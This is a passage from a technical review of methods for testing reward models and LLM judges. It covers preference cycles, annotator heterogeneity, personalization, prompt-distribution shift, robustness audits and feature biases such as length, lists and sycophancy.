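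Song and colleagues gave Tversky's gambles and similar ones to ten versions of Meta's Llama. They used Bayes factors to compare how well the data support a model that imposes transitivity with how well they support one that doesn't. Unlike an ordinary significance test, Bayes factors can provide evidence in favor of transitivity. Only 11 of 600 gave substantial evidence against it. This is consistent with Chawla and colleagues' result, because Song's team tested weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture condition, which are both less demanding than what Chawla's team tested.

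Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, assembled 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers but tested transitivity only on three LLM judges. GPT-4o's verdicts violated it in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4's in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5's in 15.3%. Without a chance baseline, it is hard to tell how many of these violations reflect more than close calls.

Many human preference datasets could not reveal a cycle. One source for LFQA-HP-1M consists of Reddit and Stack Exchange posts, and treats one comment as preferred to another if it appeared later but has a higher score. Each comment has one score, so these labels cannot form a cycle. Pairs taken from one annotator's ranking, like those OpenAI used for InstructGPT, cannot form one either. The designers in Zhu and colleagues' study also ranked their four images, so any cycles came from combining different designers' rankings, not from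 one designer's choices.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. It also found that LLM judges were more accurate but produced more cycles when they reasoned before comparing two responses. An LLM judge's cycles are therefore a poor guide to whether people's preferences cycle. They still matter when the judge ranks policies, because the ranking can depend on which baseline the policies are compared against. Chawla's team cites *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) for this problem.

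### Why the tests need many labels per pair

Testing additivity requires a choice rate for every pair, and a handful of judgments is too few to estimate one. If the true rate is 73%, five annotators will all agree 21% of the time, which makes the estimated log-odds infinite. If additivity predicts that 88% of people will choose A over C but only 60% do, a tester needs about 45 judgments on each of the three pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 80% choose A over C, the tester needs about 350 judgments per pair.

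Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, wanted to train LLM judges to predict such rates, but found that most datasets have too few annotators per pair to estimate them. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to simulate ten annotators instead. The judges that came closest to the simulated rates were trained on 50,000 prompts with one label each, rather than 5,000 prompts with ten labels each. The training algorithms also differed, so the number of prompts may not be the only reason. Still, the result suggests that a developer who spends a labeling budget sensibly for training will have too few labels per pair to test additivity.

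A separate test set solves this at moderate cost. Fifty triples with 50 judgments per pair take 7,500 judgments, or $3,750 at 50 cents each. Counting the direction of cycles requires only one judgment per pair. If the true rates are 73%, 73% and 80% on every triple, detecting the violation this way would take about 540 triples. That is about 1,600 judgments across 540 prompts, compared with 1,050 judgments on one prompt to test a single triple directly.

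### Models that drop the single score

Some researchers avoid the assumption by predicting choices between pairs directly. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a preference model that reads two responses and predicts how often people choose one over the other. Like an LLM judge that compares two responses directly, it can represent a cycle. They then look for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

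$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This policy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no other policy's responses win more than half the time against it. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Bradley-Terry gives all three the same score, so a policy that always answers A scores the same as any other, although a policy that always answers C would beat it 70% of the time. The equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time and wins half its comparisons against any opponent.

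The equilibrium is also less sensitive to small changes in the data. In an example from Munos and colleagues, when the mix of people shifts slightly, the policy that maximizes reward switches entirely from one response to another, while the equilibrium's proportions barely change. However, users may or may not want an assistant that picks its answers at random. The paper's text summarization experiments used a language model as the evaluator, so they don't show that people prefer the results.

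Comparing every pair becomes expensive when there are many responses. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, reduce the cost by giving each response a list of numbers instead of one. In the simplest version, response A has two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and the log-odds of choosing it over B are

$$s(A,B) = a_1b_2 - a_2b_1$$

If every response's second number is 1, this equals the Bradley-Terry margin a₁ − b₁. But if the three responses are arrows of length 1 pointing 120 degrees apart, each beats the next 70% of the time.

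This general preference model was 100% accurate on four sets of cyclic preferences, where Bradley-Terry models scored between 50% and 63%. A single score per response can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so 63% is close to the limit. The researchers constructed the cycles from existing ratings of responses by changing the criterion from pair to pair, so that A might beat B on honesty and B beat C on helpfulness. The experiment therefore shows that the model can represent cycles, but it doesn't show whether people's preferences contain them.

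The general preference model's gains on ordinary benchmarks don't show that people's preferences contain cycles. On RewardBench, it beat Bradley-Terry by 7.4 points with a small base model, but by only 1.3 points with a larger one. RewardBench fixes the better response in each pair in advance, so a richer output could help for reasons unrelated to cycles. Policies trained with the general model also wrote longer responses. In one comparison judged by GPT-4 Turbo, the general model's policy had a win rate of 48%, against 44% for the Bradley-Terry policy, but after an adjustment for length the rates were 38% and 42%.

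In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the ordinary score and add a separate cyclic term. They prove that a general preference model of fixed size can't always represent both a cycle and a response that beats everything in it, whereas a model with a separate score can easily represent both. With a small base model, their method scored about a point higher than the baselines on RewardBench 2. A tester could also use the split as a diagnostic, by fitting human choices with and without the cyclic term and checking which version better predicts how often people prefer each response in pairs left out of the fit. If the cyclic term doesn't improve predictions on well-measured triples, there is little reason to give up the single score.

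### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, a property they call order consistency. Their alternative to Bradley-Terry is an ordinary classifier that takes one response as input and predicts whether it won its comparison. They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 experimental runs, varying the language model, the level of label noise and the amount of data.

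For best-of-n sampling, their argument addresses failures of additivity but not cycles, because it assumes that each response has a fixed true worth, and so that a correct order exists. It also requires training to recover that order, which may not happen. In the earlier example, where A beats both rivals 60% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, B wins 65% of its comparisons and A wins 60%. The classifier would therefore put B first, just as Bradley-Terry does.

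Margins matter again when training trades one prompt off against another. Suppose an update raises the reward by 4 on 40% of prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest. The average reward rises by 0.4, but even if Bradley-Terry is exactly right, people prefer the new responses only 46% of the time. Munos and colleagues make the general point that maximizing reward can conflict with maximizing how often people prefer the policy. The ranking of responses within each prompt isn't enough to determine which goal a developer should choose.

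The comparisons a tester needs depend on how the reward model is used. For best-of-n sampling, people can compare the reward model's top pick with each of the next few responses. If a majority prefers the top pick every time, a cycle among the others doesn't matter. If a majority prefers one of the others, the tester should collect comparisons for all the remaining pairs in that group to find out whether the reward model missed a clear winner or no clear winner exists. Reinforcement learning also uses the margins between scores, so the tester needs the choice rates too.

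## Testing whether one reward model fits different people

Even a choice rate based on hundreds of judgments can mislead if it mixes people who want different things. Suppose 60% of people choose A over B nine times in ten, and the other 40% choose A only one time in ten. The pooled rate is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 58%, the same as if each person chose A 58% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fits a margin of 0.32 to both populations and passes a calibration test on each.

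A policy that always answers A won't disappoint anyone much if everyone is nearly indifferent, but if there are two camps, it gives 40% of people a response they would reject nine times in ten. A model that ignores who is choosing can predict at most 58% of choices in either population, so the ordinary label ceiling can't distinguish the two. With two camps, a model given each person's camp could predict 90% of choices.

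Pooling people's choices can also change which response a reward model ranks first. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) imagine that a third of people strongly favor long summaries, a third strongly favor short ones and a third slightly favor medium ones. In the pooled choices, the medium summary beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, so a reward model ranks it first, although its average reward across people is the lowest. Shirali and colleagues call this promoting mediocrity, but the medium summary could also be seen as a fair compromise, since two-thirds of people prefer it to the short one and two-thirds prefer it to the long one. Choosing between these descriptions requires knowing how strongly people feel, and Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons can't reveal the average strength.

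Shirali and colleagues also prove that even when each person's preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model, the group's pooled preferences might not, so pooling alone can make additivity fail.

### Majority cycles among consistent people

The three rankings that produced a cycle in one person's choices between gambles can also come from three different readers. If the first ranks three responses A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each reader's preferences are transitive, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair again predicts three ties, even though no reader is indifferent between any two responses.

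It is unclear how common such cycles are. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, simulated random mixes of the six possible rankings of three responses and found a majority cycle in about 6% of them. They also prove that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows, and conclude that reward models can't fully represent human preferences.

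That conclusion goes too far, because the theorem is about a panel of fixed size, which may be as small as three people, whose members draw their rankings at random from a model that gives each response a fixed weight. In a large population that follows this model, the odds of preferring one response to another equal the ratio of their weights, as in the Bradley-Terry model. If the weights differ, the cycles occur because the panel is small, and they disappear as more people join. The 6% figure is more relevant to large populations, but it is based on the assumption that every mix of rankings is equally likely, and real tastes may be much more alike or more divided.

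### Data that can tell these cases apart

Repeat labels can tell apart the two populations in the opening example. In both, two people picked at random disagree 48.7% of the time. With two camps, one person asked twice gives different answers only 18% of the time, whereas a nearly indifferent person does so 48.7% of the time. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that this gap measures lasting differences between people:

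$$P(\text{two people disagree}) - P(\text{one person changes answer}) = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Here τ is the variance of people's average answers, counting A as +1 and B as −1. Detecting a gap as large as the one in the example takes only about 35 people who answer twice and 35 pairs of different people. The formula assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on memory of the first.

A tie button can separate non-attitudes from ordinary noise, which repeated comparisons can't do. Saravanan and colleagues point out that the right response depends on the cause. Noise calls for more labels, lasting differences may call for personalization, and frequent ties suggest asking the user what they want.

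To find out which people belong to which camp, the tester also needs several choices from each person and a way to link them, for which a random code per annotator is enough. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that if each person makes only one pairwise choice, no number of people is enough to identify hidden types. In the proof, half the population has one set of tastes and the other half has the exact opposite. Every pair then splits 50 to 50 whatever those tastes are, as it would if everyone were indifferent.

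Asking each person to pick the best of three responses can get around this. Suppose half of people prefer longer answers and half prefer shorter ones, by a margin of 3 for each step from short to medium to long. Comparisons between any two lengths then split evenly. But when people choose among all three, only 5% pick the medium answer, compared with a third if everyone were indifferent. Having each person rank all the responses also shows directly whether a majority cycle comes from individually consistent people.

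The three-way result requires that the reward be a weighted sum of known features, that the responses vary enough on those features, and that people's tastes be unrelated to the responses they see. The last condition can easily fail when users write their own prompts. In a simulation with two opposite personality types and a third type, Chidambaram and colleagues found that three-way choices raised accuracy on the opposite types from 52% and 55% to 58%. When the researchers supplied the types and plenty of data, accuracy was 76% and 77%, so hidden types can be hard to find even when they are identifiable in principle.

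### Holding out people and groups

Ordinary held-out accuracy mostly measures how well the reward model predicts the choices of annotators it was trained on, but most users never labeled any training data. The tester should therefore put each annotator's labels entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. A stricter test leaves a whole group, such as one country or profession, out of training.

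Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, show that collecting more labels from the same people leaves an error that only more people can reduce. The same is true of a test set. Suppose accuracy averages 70% and varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points. With m people and n labels from each, the standard error of the average is

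$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01 + 0.20/n}{m}}$$

With 20 people labeling 50 pairs each, the standard error is 2.6 points. Collecting ten times as many labels from the same people reduces it only to 2.3, whereas collecting one label each from 1,000 people reduces it to 1.4. But one label per person can't show which people differ from each other, so a sensible design has most people label a few pairs and a smaller number label many, including repeats.

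The tester should then report accuracy and calibration for each group, beside that group's own label ceiling. In this invented example, the groups supply the same shares of the comparisons throughout:

| Group | Share of comparisons | Accuracy | Label ceiling | Choice rate where the model predicts 73% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 60% | 72% | 75% | 79% |
| Retirees | 20% | 62% | 65% | 70% |
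| Nurses | 20% | 66% | 80% | 58% |

The pooled accuracy is 69%. The pooled choice rate in the last column is exactly 73%, so the model looks well calibrated. The model's accuracy is lowest for retirees, but it is only three points below the ceiling set by their choices. The model fits nurses worst, because its accuracy for them is 14 points below their ceiling and its predictions are badly overconfident.

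The worst group's shortfall is worth reporting separately from the average, since the average can improve while that group does worse. But with many groups, one will look bad by chance. If 20 groups all have a true accuracy of 70% and the tester collects 200 comparisons from each, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 64% on average. The tester should collect a fresh sample from the worst group before concluding that its shortfall is real.

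*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tested one public reward model on a held-out 15% of PRISM's participants in each of seven countries. Its accuracy ranged from 51.6% for Mexico to 64.1% for South Africa. The Mexican participants' choices might have been noisier, and the highest achievable accuracy for each country is hard to estimate because PRISM participants each held their own conversations. But further training on other Mexican participants' choices raised the accuracy for Mexico to 60.9%, which suggests that the original model had missed something predictable. The same kind of training lowered accuracy for South Africa to 61.8%.

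Oh and colleagues also tried training only on pairs where a country's participants disagreed with the public model. Average accuracy fell to 46.9%, worse than chance. These pairs include participants' mistakes as well as real cultural differences, and they leave out everything people agree on.

### Reward models and African American Language

African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 RewardBench comparisons and on the same comparisons with the prompts and responses translated into AAL by rule-based software. All 17 were less accurate on the translations, by 4 points on average and by as much as 7. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models.

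The researchers reused the original labels, assuming that translation doesn't change which response is better. No AAL speakers compared the translated responses. The experiment therefore shows that the models' rankings are sensitive to dialect, but it doesn't measure how well those rankings predict AAL speakers' preferences.

The translations may also exaggerate the effect. The software spells out some pronunciations, so one response has "uploat" for "upload". In an earlier validation, AAL-speaking students rated similar translations 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues found that all 17 models favored the original mainstream English responses over the translations. They then compared 2,365 real AAL texts, mostly tweets, with human translations into mainstream English. Six models favored mainstream English, nine favored AAL and two showed no clear difference. This comparison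 isn't conclusive either, because the texts had no prompts and were unlike chatbot responses. Adding the same number of misspellings to the mainstream English originals would show how much of the 4-point drop comes from spelling alone.

When the prompt was in African American Language (AAL), all 17 models still scored mainstream English responses higher than AAL ones. Some AAL speakers may want mainstream English responses. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers found an AAL chatbot less desirable than one that used standard English. The missing test is to have AAL speakers write the prompts and choose between the responses.

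### Opinions and demographic groups

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models' scores with the answers 60 demographic groups gave to 493 US survey questions. Each model scored every possible answer to a question. Elle converted these scores into shares that add up to 100% and measured how closely they matched each group's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The match depended more on the model than on the group. In a similar comparison with all PRISM participants, it ranged from 0.732 for one model to 0.930 for another. But the order of the US groups, from best matched to worst, tended to be similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, and the models matched Southerners with less formal education best.

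This doesn't prove that the models learned the same opinions. A model whose scores are close together gives every answer nearly the same share, so it best matches groups whose answers are evenly spread. Multiplying its scores by ten would change the match without changing which answers it ranks highest. It would be useful to check whether a dummy model that scores all answers equally puts the groups in the same order. People may also hold an opinion without preferring chatbot responses that express it.

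Comparing demographic groups may not reveal differences in preferences. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgments of which action was preferable in various scenarios, with ten annotators per scenario. People of different nationalities, ages and genders chose actions that show a particular trait at consistent rates. These rates are averages, so groups could still disagree about individual scenarios.

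The tester can instead group people by their choices. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) sorted 21 annotators into two groups and trained a reward model for each. The two models were 53.2% and 52.7% accurate, compared with 52.1% for a single model, but gains that small could be due to chance. The tester can check whether such groups are real by forming them from half of each person's choices and seeing whether they predict the other half.

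### When personalization is worth the cost

A personalized reward model adjusts its scores to the user. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on pooled preferences serves an "average user" who may not exist. Personalization could help a lot when people have firm, opposite preferences, as in the opening example.

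But learning about each person takes data. In one experiment, *One Adapts to Any* (2026) used 50 labeled pairs to adapt to each new user, after training on 100 or 150 pairs from each earlier user. If each comparison takes a minute, a new user would spend 50 minutes labeling.

With less data, a personalized model can treat random variation in a person's choices as a preference. Suppose everyone chooses the longer of two answers 60% of the time. In nine comparisons, 27% of people will choose the shorter answer more often, and a model based on those choices alone would serve them worse than a pooled model. With 49 comparisons, the figure falls to 8%. Barreto and colleagues reduce the amount of data each user must provide by learning a set of features from everyone and then only a weight for each feature from the new user. They also show that when people agree, a model that doesn't use identity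 is often the better choice.

Published results are mixed. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) found that on one task, reward models trained on individual users' data selected worse responses than a single model trained on everyone's data. On another task, the single model did no better than random selection.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers, each for a different user with a written list of what that user wanted. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to satisfy the list (the chosen answer) and another to avoid satisfying it (the rejected answer). The highest accuracy at picking the chosen answer in any of three subject areas was 75.9%, also by Gemini 3 Flash. The general reward models received no information about the user in this test, so they must have relied on qualities that most people tend to like. Human annotators did find the rejected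 answers somewhat less helpful, rating them between 4.3 and 4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.9 or more for almost all groups of chosen answers.

Adding the user's earlier questions to the input made the general models less accurate. Their accuracy recovered when a separate model first turned those questions into a list of the user's likely wishes. In each subject area, the best model fine-tuned for personalization scored about 8 to 12 points below the best general model. The test was hard for personalized models because the benchmark has only one question per user, and some of these models are designed to learn from several.

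Ma and colleagues give weak evidence for their claim that their benchmark predicts how well a reward model will guide a policy. Across six reward models, the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the policy's results was 0.26 for best-of-n sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. With six models, a correlation needs to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The users also never chose between the answers, so the benchmark tests whether a model follows the written lists.

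Predicting each person's choices more accurately can also do harm. If a user likes flattery, a personalized reward model becomes more accurate by rewarding it. Gârbacea acknowledges the risks of manipulation and filter bubbles, and proposes personalizing only within safety limits that apply to everyone.

Before adopting personalization, a developer can train a pooled reward model and a personalized one on the same choices. The developer can then test both on new choices by the same people, and on choices by new people after collecting 5, 20 and 50 comparisons from each. The developer should then repeat the training with the annotators' identities shuffled. If the personalized model keeps its advantage, that advantage doesn't come from knowing the person.

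## Testing on new prompts and writing styles

A reward model can match its users' preferences and still lose accuracy when they ask for different things than the annotators did. Part of that loss comes only from changes in how common each kind of prompt is, so a tester can predict that part without new labels.

### Reweighting by the mix of prompts

Suppose a reward model has an accuracy of 78% on factual questions and 60% on requests for emotional support. On the training mix of 80% factual and 20% emotional support prompts, its overall accuracy is 74.4%. If users' prompts are 40% factual and 60% emotional support, the predicted accuracy is 0.4 × 78% + 0.6 × 60% = 67.2%. Overall accuracy drops because users send a larger share of the harder prompts, even though accuracy on each kind stays the same.

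In general, if a share q_k of deployment prompts are of kind k, and a_k is the measured accuracy on that kind, then

$$A_{\text{deployment}} = \sum_k q_k\,a_k$$

The tester can get the same result by weighting each test comparison of kind k by q_k/p_k, where p_k is that kind's share of the test data. Here each factual comparison gets a weight of 0.5 and each emotional-support comparison a weight of 3. The same weights work for the Brier score and for choice rates.

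Suppose fresh labels from deployment show an accuracy of 61%. The new mix explains only 7 of the 13 points lost. Before looking for a cause of the other 6, the tester should check that they aren't due to chance. With 1,000 old comparisons and 1,000 fresh ones, the unexplained gap is 6.2 points, give or take 5.2, so it is probably real but could be as small as one point. The uncertainty is large because the prediction relies heavily on only 200 old comparisons about emotional support.

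The next step is to measure accuracy on each kind of prompt in the fresh labels. If it is 76% on factual questions and 51% on emotional support, nearly all of the unexplained loss comes from emotional support.

That might still be due to a change in the mix of prompts, because the formula works only if accuracy within each category stays the same, and it can change when the mix of topics within a category does. Suppose the old emotional-support prompts were 80% about exam nerves, where accuracy is 65%, and 20% about bereavement, where it is 40%, giving the original 60% overall. If 56% of users' emotional-support prompts are about bereavement, accuracy falls to 51% even though the model does as well as before on each topic. The formula would have predicted this drop if the categories had been finer, but each would then contain fewer test comparisons. Accuracy within a category can also change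 because different people are choosing between responses or because training the policy has changed its responses, and reweighting the prompts corrects for neither.

The formula cannot account for kinds of prompt that are absent from the test data, because it needs a measured accuracy for each kind. Suppose 10% of users' prompts are about legal disputes and the test data contain none. If the predicted accuracy on the other 90% is 67.2%, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 60.5% to 70.5%. Only labels on legal prompts can narrow that range. If the training data also contain no legal prompts, the tester has little reason to assume that accuracy on them will resemble accuracy on other prompts.

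### Accuracy and calibration on unfamiliar text

In an early experiment, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* tested how well one small reward model predicted people's choices between summaries when the prompts, the responses or both were unfamiliar. The researchers took English texts and their summaries, machine-translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and kept the original labels.

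| Text in a new language | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

Unfamiliar responses did more damage than unfamiliar prompts, and they made the model more overconfident. The researchers then scrambled the English text by randomly inserting, deleting and replacing words. Light scrambling of the responses lowered accuracy faster than confidence, so calibration got worse. With heavy scrambling, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original text. But good calibration is little use if every prediction is near 50%. The researchers also warn that people's original choices may no longer apply to heavily scrambled text.

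Even completely random prompts reduced accuracy less than the researchers expected. This may be because the model judges a summary largely without checking it against the source, rather than because it is robust. A tester can check this by pairing each good summary with the wrong article. People would reject the mismatched summary, so its score should drop sharply.

The same researchers tried to detect unfamiliar text from the scores alone, without labels. They used the energy score, −log(e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}), where r_A and r_B are the two responses' scores. It ranked a pair with a translated prompt as more unfamiliar than an ordinary pair only 63% of the time, and a pair with translated responses 73% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. This may be because the energy score depends on the overall level of the scores, which comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine. A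 tester could use it to choose which prompts to label first, but not to decide which are safe to leave unlabeled.

### New wording and new subjects

Reward models that do equally well on familiar data can fail on different kinds of unfamiliar data. The clearest evidence comes from comparing explicit and implicit reward models. An explicit reward model has an output layer that produces a score. An implicit one, as in DPO, is a language model whose probabilities serve as scores.

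Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same preferences. The explicit model won 52% of the matchups on new data from the same source and more than 90% on data from other sources. In one experiment, the prompts changed from Reddit posts to news articles while the same annotators supplied the labels. This design is worth copying because a fall in accuracy between datasets with different annotators could come from the annotators instead of the prompts.

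Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, separated changes of wording from changes of subject. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from six small language models, and averaged the results:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Same source, with responses paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
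| General chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Math | Math from another benchmark, worded differently | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The two kinds of reward model trained on math both had a held-out accuracy of 97% on familiar data. When the wording changed, the implicit model's accuracy fell to chance, and on chat and code both models performed at chance. Held-out accuracy therefore did not predict either failure.

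In a simpler experiment, Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer responses that agree with a statement over responses that disagree, then tested them on paraphrases of those responses. The explicit models were right every time and the implicit ones only 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. Implicit models are so sensitive to wording because they raise a response's score by making its exact words more probable. Making "yes" more probable as the first word makes other words less probable, often most of all the words that could replace it, such as "certainly". Training can therefore lower the score of a response that means the same thing as the chosen one.

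Implicit reward models trained on chat did better on math and code than on chat, which shows that accuracies on different datasets aren't directly comparable. Math and code problems usually have right answers, while preferences between chat responses are often close calls, so the highest accuracy the labels allow probably differs between datasets. GPT-4 supplied the chat labels, so these experiments test how well a language model's preferences carry over to new data, and people's preferences might carry over differently.

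### Reward Auditor, step by step

Small changes in wording or format may reduce a reward model's confidence without changing which response it favors, a drop that accuracy does not measure. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical test for such drops.

1. Take pairs of responses with a known preferred response. For each pair, compute the model's confidence, which is the Bradley-Terry probability that people choose the preferred one.

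2. Apply one kind of change to every pair. Five kinds alter the prompt: added quotation marks, extra spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web link, and typos. The other five alter the responses: synonyms, extra length, Markdown formatting, translation, and translation combined with formatting.

3. Compute the confidence again and subtract it from the original. Comparing each pair with itself removes differences in difficulty between pairs.

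4. Test whether the average fall is larger than chance would produce. If the change has no effect, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The software therefore flips the signs of the differences at random many times and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one. If that happens c times in B rounds, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1).

5. Divide the average fall by the standard deviation of the differences. This is the effect size.

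6. Adjust for the number of tests, and report a failure only if the fall is statistically significant and its effect size exceeds a tolerance chosen by the tester.

Suppose average confidence falls from 73% to 70% over 100 pairs, and the differences have a standard deviation of 15 points. The effect size is 0.2. If 24 of 999 random rounds give a result at least as extreme, the p-value is 25/1,000, or 0.025.

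The sign flips are useful because ordinary paired t-tests assume that the differences follow a bell curve, and they often don't. Zang and colleagues confirmed this mismatch for nearly every model they examined.

The adjustment matters here because testing 26 models on ten changes takes 260 tests. Zang and colleagues use a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. The standard procedure finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most 0.05k/L, where L is the number of tests, and flags the k smallest. With ten tests, three p-values of 0.012 would all be flagged, because 0.05 × 3/10 is 0.015. Dividing 0.05 by the number of tests would instead set the threshold at 0.005. Their version also loosens the threshold for a group of changes, such as those to responses, when more of that group's effects appear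 to be real.

On chat prompts, 22 of the 26 reward models lost significant confidence on at least one change. Fifteen did so on changes to both prompts and responses, although the figure given in the paper's text is 21. Translation affected 22 models and synonyms 20. There were far fewer failures on math and code, but many on safety prompts.

To test whether these failures matter in training, the researchers picked five low-risk and five high-risk reward models. They used each to train one policy on ordinary data and another on altered prompts and responses, then had GPT-5 compare the two. The higher a reward model's risk, the worse the second policy did, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The change in the reward model's accuracy was a much weaker predictor, with a correlation of −0.26.

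The correlation of −0.88 is weaker evidence than it looks because the models came from the two extremes of risk. If every high-risk model did worse than every low-risk one, but risk did not predict performance within either group, the correlation would still average −0.76. The researchers also set the tolerance for this experiment after seeing its results, using the largest effect that was not significant.

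Effect size is also an awkward basis for a tolerance. A fall of 3 points with a standard deviation of 15 and a fall of 0.3 points with a standard deviation of 1.5 both give an effect size of 0.2, but only the first is likely to matter. It is better to also report the fall in percentage points.

Finally, the test counts only falls in confidence as failures. On safety prompts that the model should accept, adding Markdown raised one model's confidence by 1.25 standard deviations, which the test doesn't count as a problem. When testing whether formatting affects the scores when it shouldn't, a large rise is as much a failure as a large fall.

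### Checking that the rewrite left preferences alone

Reward Auditor assumes that people would still prefer the same response, and just as strongly, after the prompt or responses are changed. That is plausible when the change is a stray space in the prompt, but much less so when the responses are rewritten.

Two of the paper's ten examples show the problem. One original response calls the Danish dish flæskesteg "roast beef" and then says it contains pork belly. The synonym version corrects this to roasted pork. If the original was the worse response in its pair, the correction ought to make the reward model less confident. In the example of added length, the original response correctly works out that the 23rd of a month is a Tuesday, but the longer version says it is a Wednesday.

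Even a perfect translation can change people's preferences. Someone who asks a question in English and receives two answers in Chinese may not be able to read either, so a reward model's prediction near 50% would be right.

The remedy is to randomly show some people the original pair and others the altered pair. If the reward model predicts that the share choosing the preferred response will fall by ten points, it passes if the share does fall by that much, say from 80% to 70%, and fails if the share stays at 80%. Detecting a ten-point fall takes about 290 judgments of each version. Those judgments can cover many pairs, since the aim is to check a kind of rewrite rather than a particular response.

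If people can't judge every rewrite, they can at least check a random sample for changed facts. The tester can then repeat the test without the kinds of rewrite that often change facts.

### Comparing reactions to a single feature

Reward Auditor uses changes that are not supposed to affect people's preferences. A controlled edit to a feature such as length may affect them, so the tester needs to know how much people care about that feature. Suppose adding jargon to an answer raises its score by 0.8. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that 69% of people prefer the version with jargon. If only 35% do, their choices imply a margin of −0.6, and the reward model overvalues the jargon by 1.4.

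Comparing a reward model's choices with people's can show that an apparent bias is a reasonable preference. In the experiments by Bharadwaj and colleagues described earlier, reward models chose answers with lists 89.5% of the time. But people liked the lists too, and the models conflicted with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, the lowest rate of any feature. A tester who looked only at the scores would have considered lists the worst problem.

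A reward model can also match people's average reaction and still disagree with them on individual pairs. People and reward models each chose the sycophantic version about half the time, but often on different pairs. If each favors flattery on half the pairs, independently of the other, they will disagree on about half of them. LLM judges had a clearer bias and chose the sycophantic version 75% to 85% of the time. The tester should therefore report both the average reaction and the disagreement on individual pairs.

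Some of these biases may come from the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the dataset used to train all four of their reward models. When only one response in a pair had a list, that response was the chosen one 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. In the edited pairs, however, these features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with the models' choices (0.36). The features may have appeared alongside better content in the training data, whereas the edits tried to keep the content the same.

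Further training, on pairs in which the exaggerated version loses, modestly reduced conflicts with the human majority, from 39.4% to 32.5%. But always marking the version with a list as worse teaches the model to give lists lower scores even where people want them.

### Finding features nobody thought to test

Testers usually edit features they already suspect of affecting the score. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to propose other features. The model reads two responses and suggests what made one score higher, such as a particular way of opening. The software then adds that feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. Requiring both results guards against edits that change the score for an unrelated reason.

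After training on these results, the best version for one reward model proposed features that passed both checks only 48% of the time, up from 32%. Plausible explanations of a score are therefore often wrong and need to be tested. Passing both checks shows only that a feature affects the score, and people still have to decide whether it should.

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) helps testers decide which known features to test first. It measures how strongly the scores for a new set of responses vary with features such as length, confidence and sycophancy, and how much the scores would change if the reward model relied less on each. The method needs no human labels, so a tester can run it on deployment data before paying for any. A high ranking does not prove bias, because a feature can vary with the quality of the responses.

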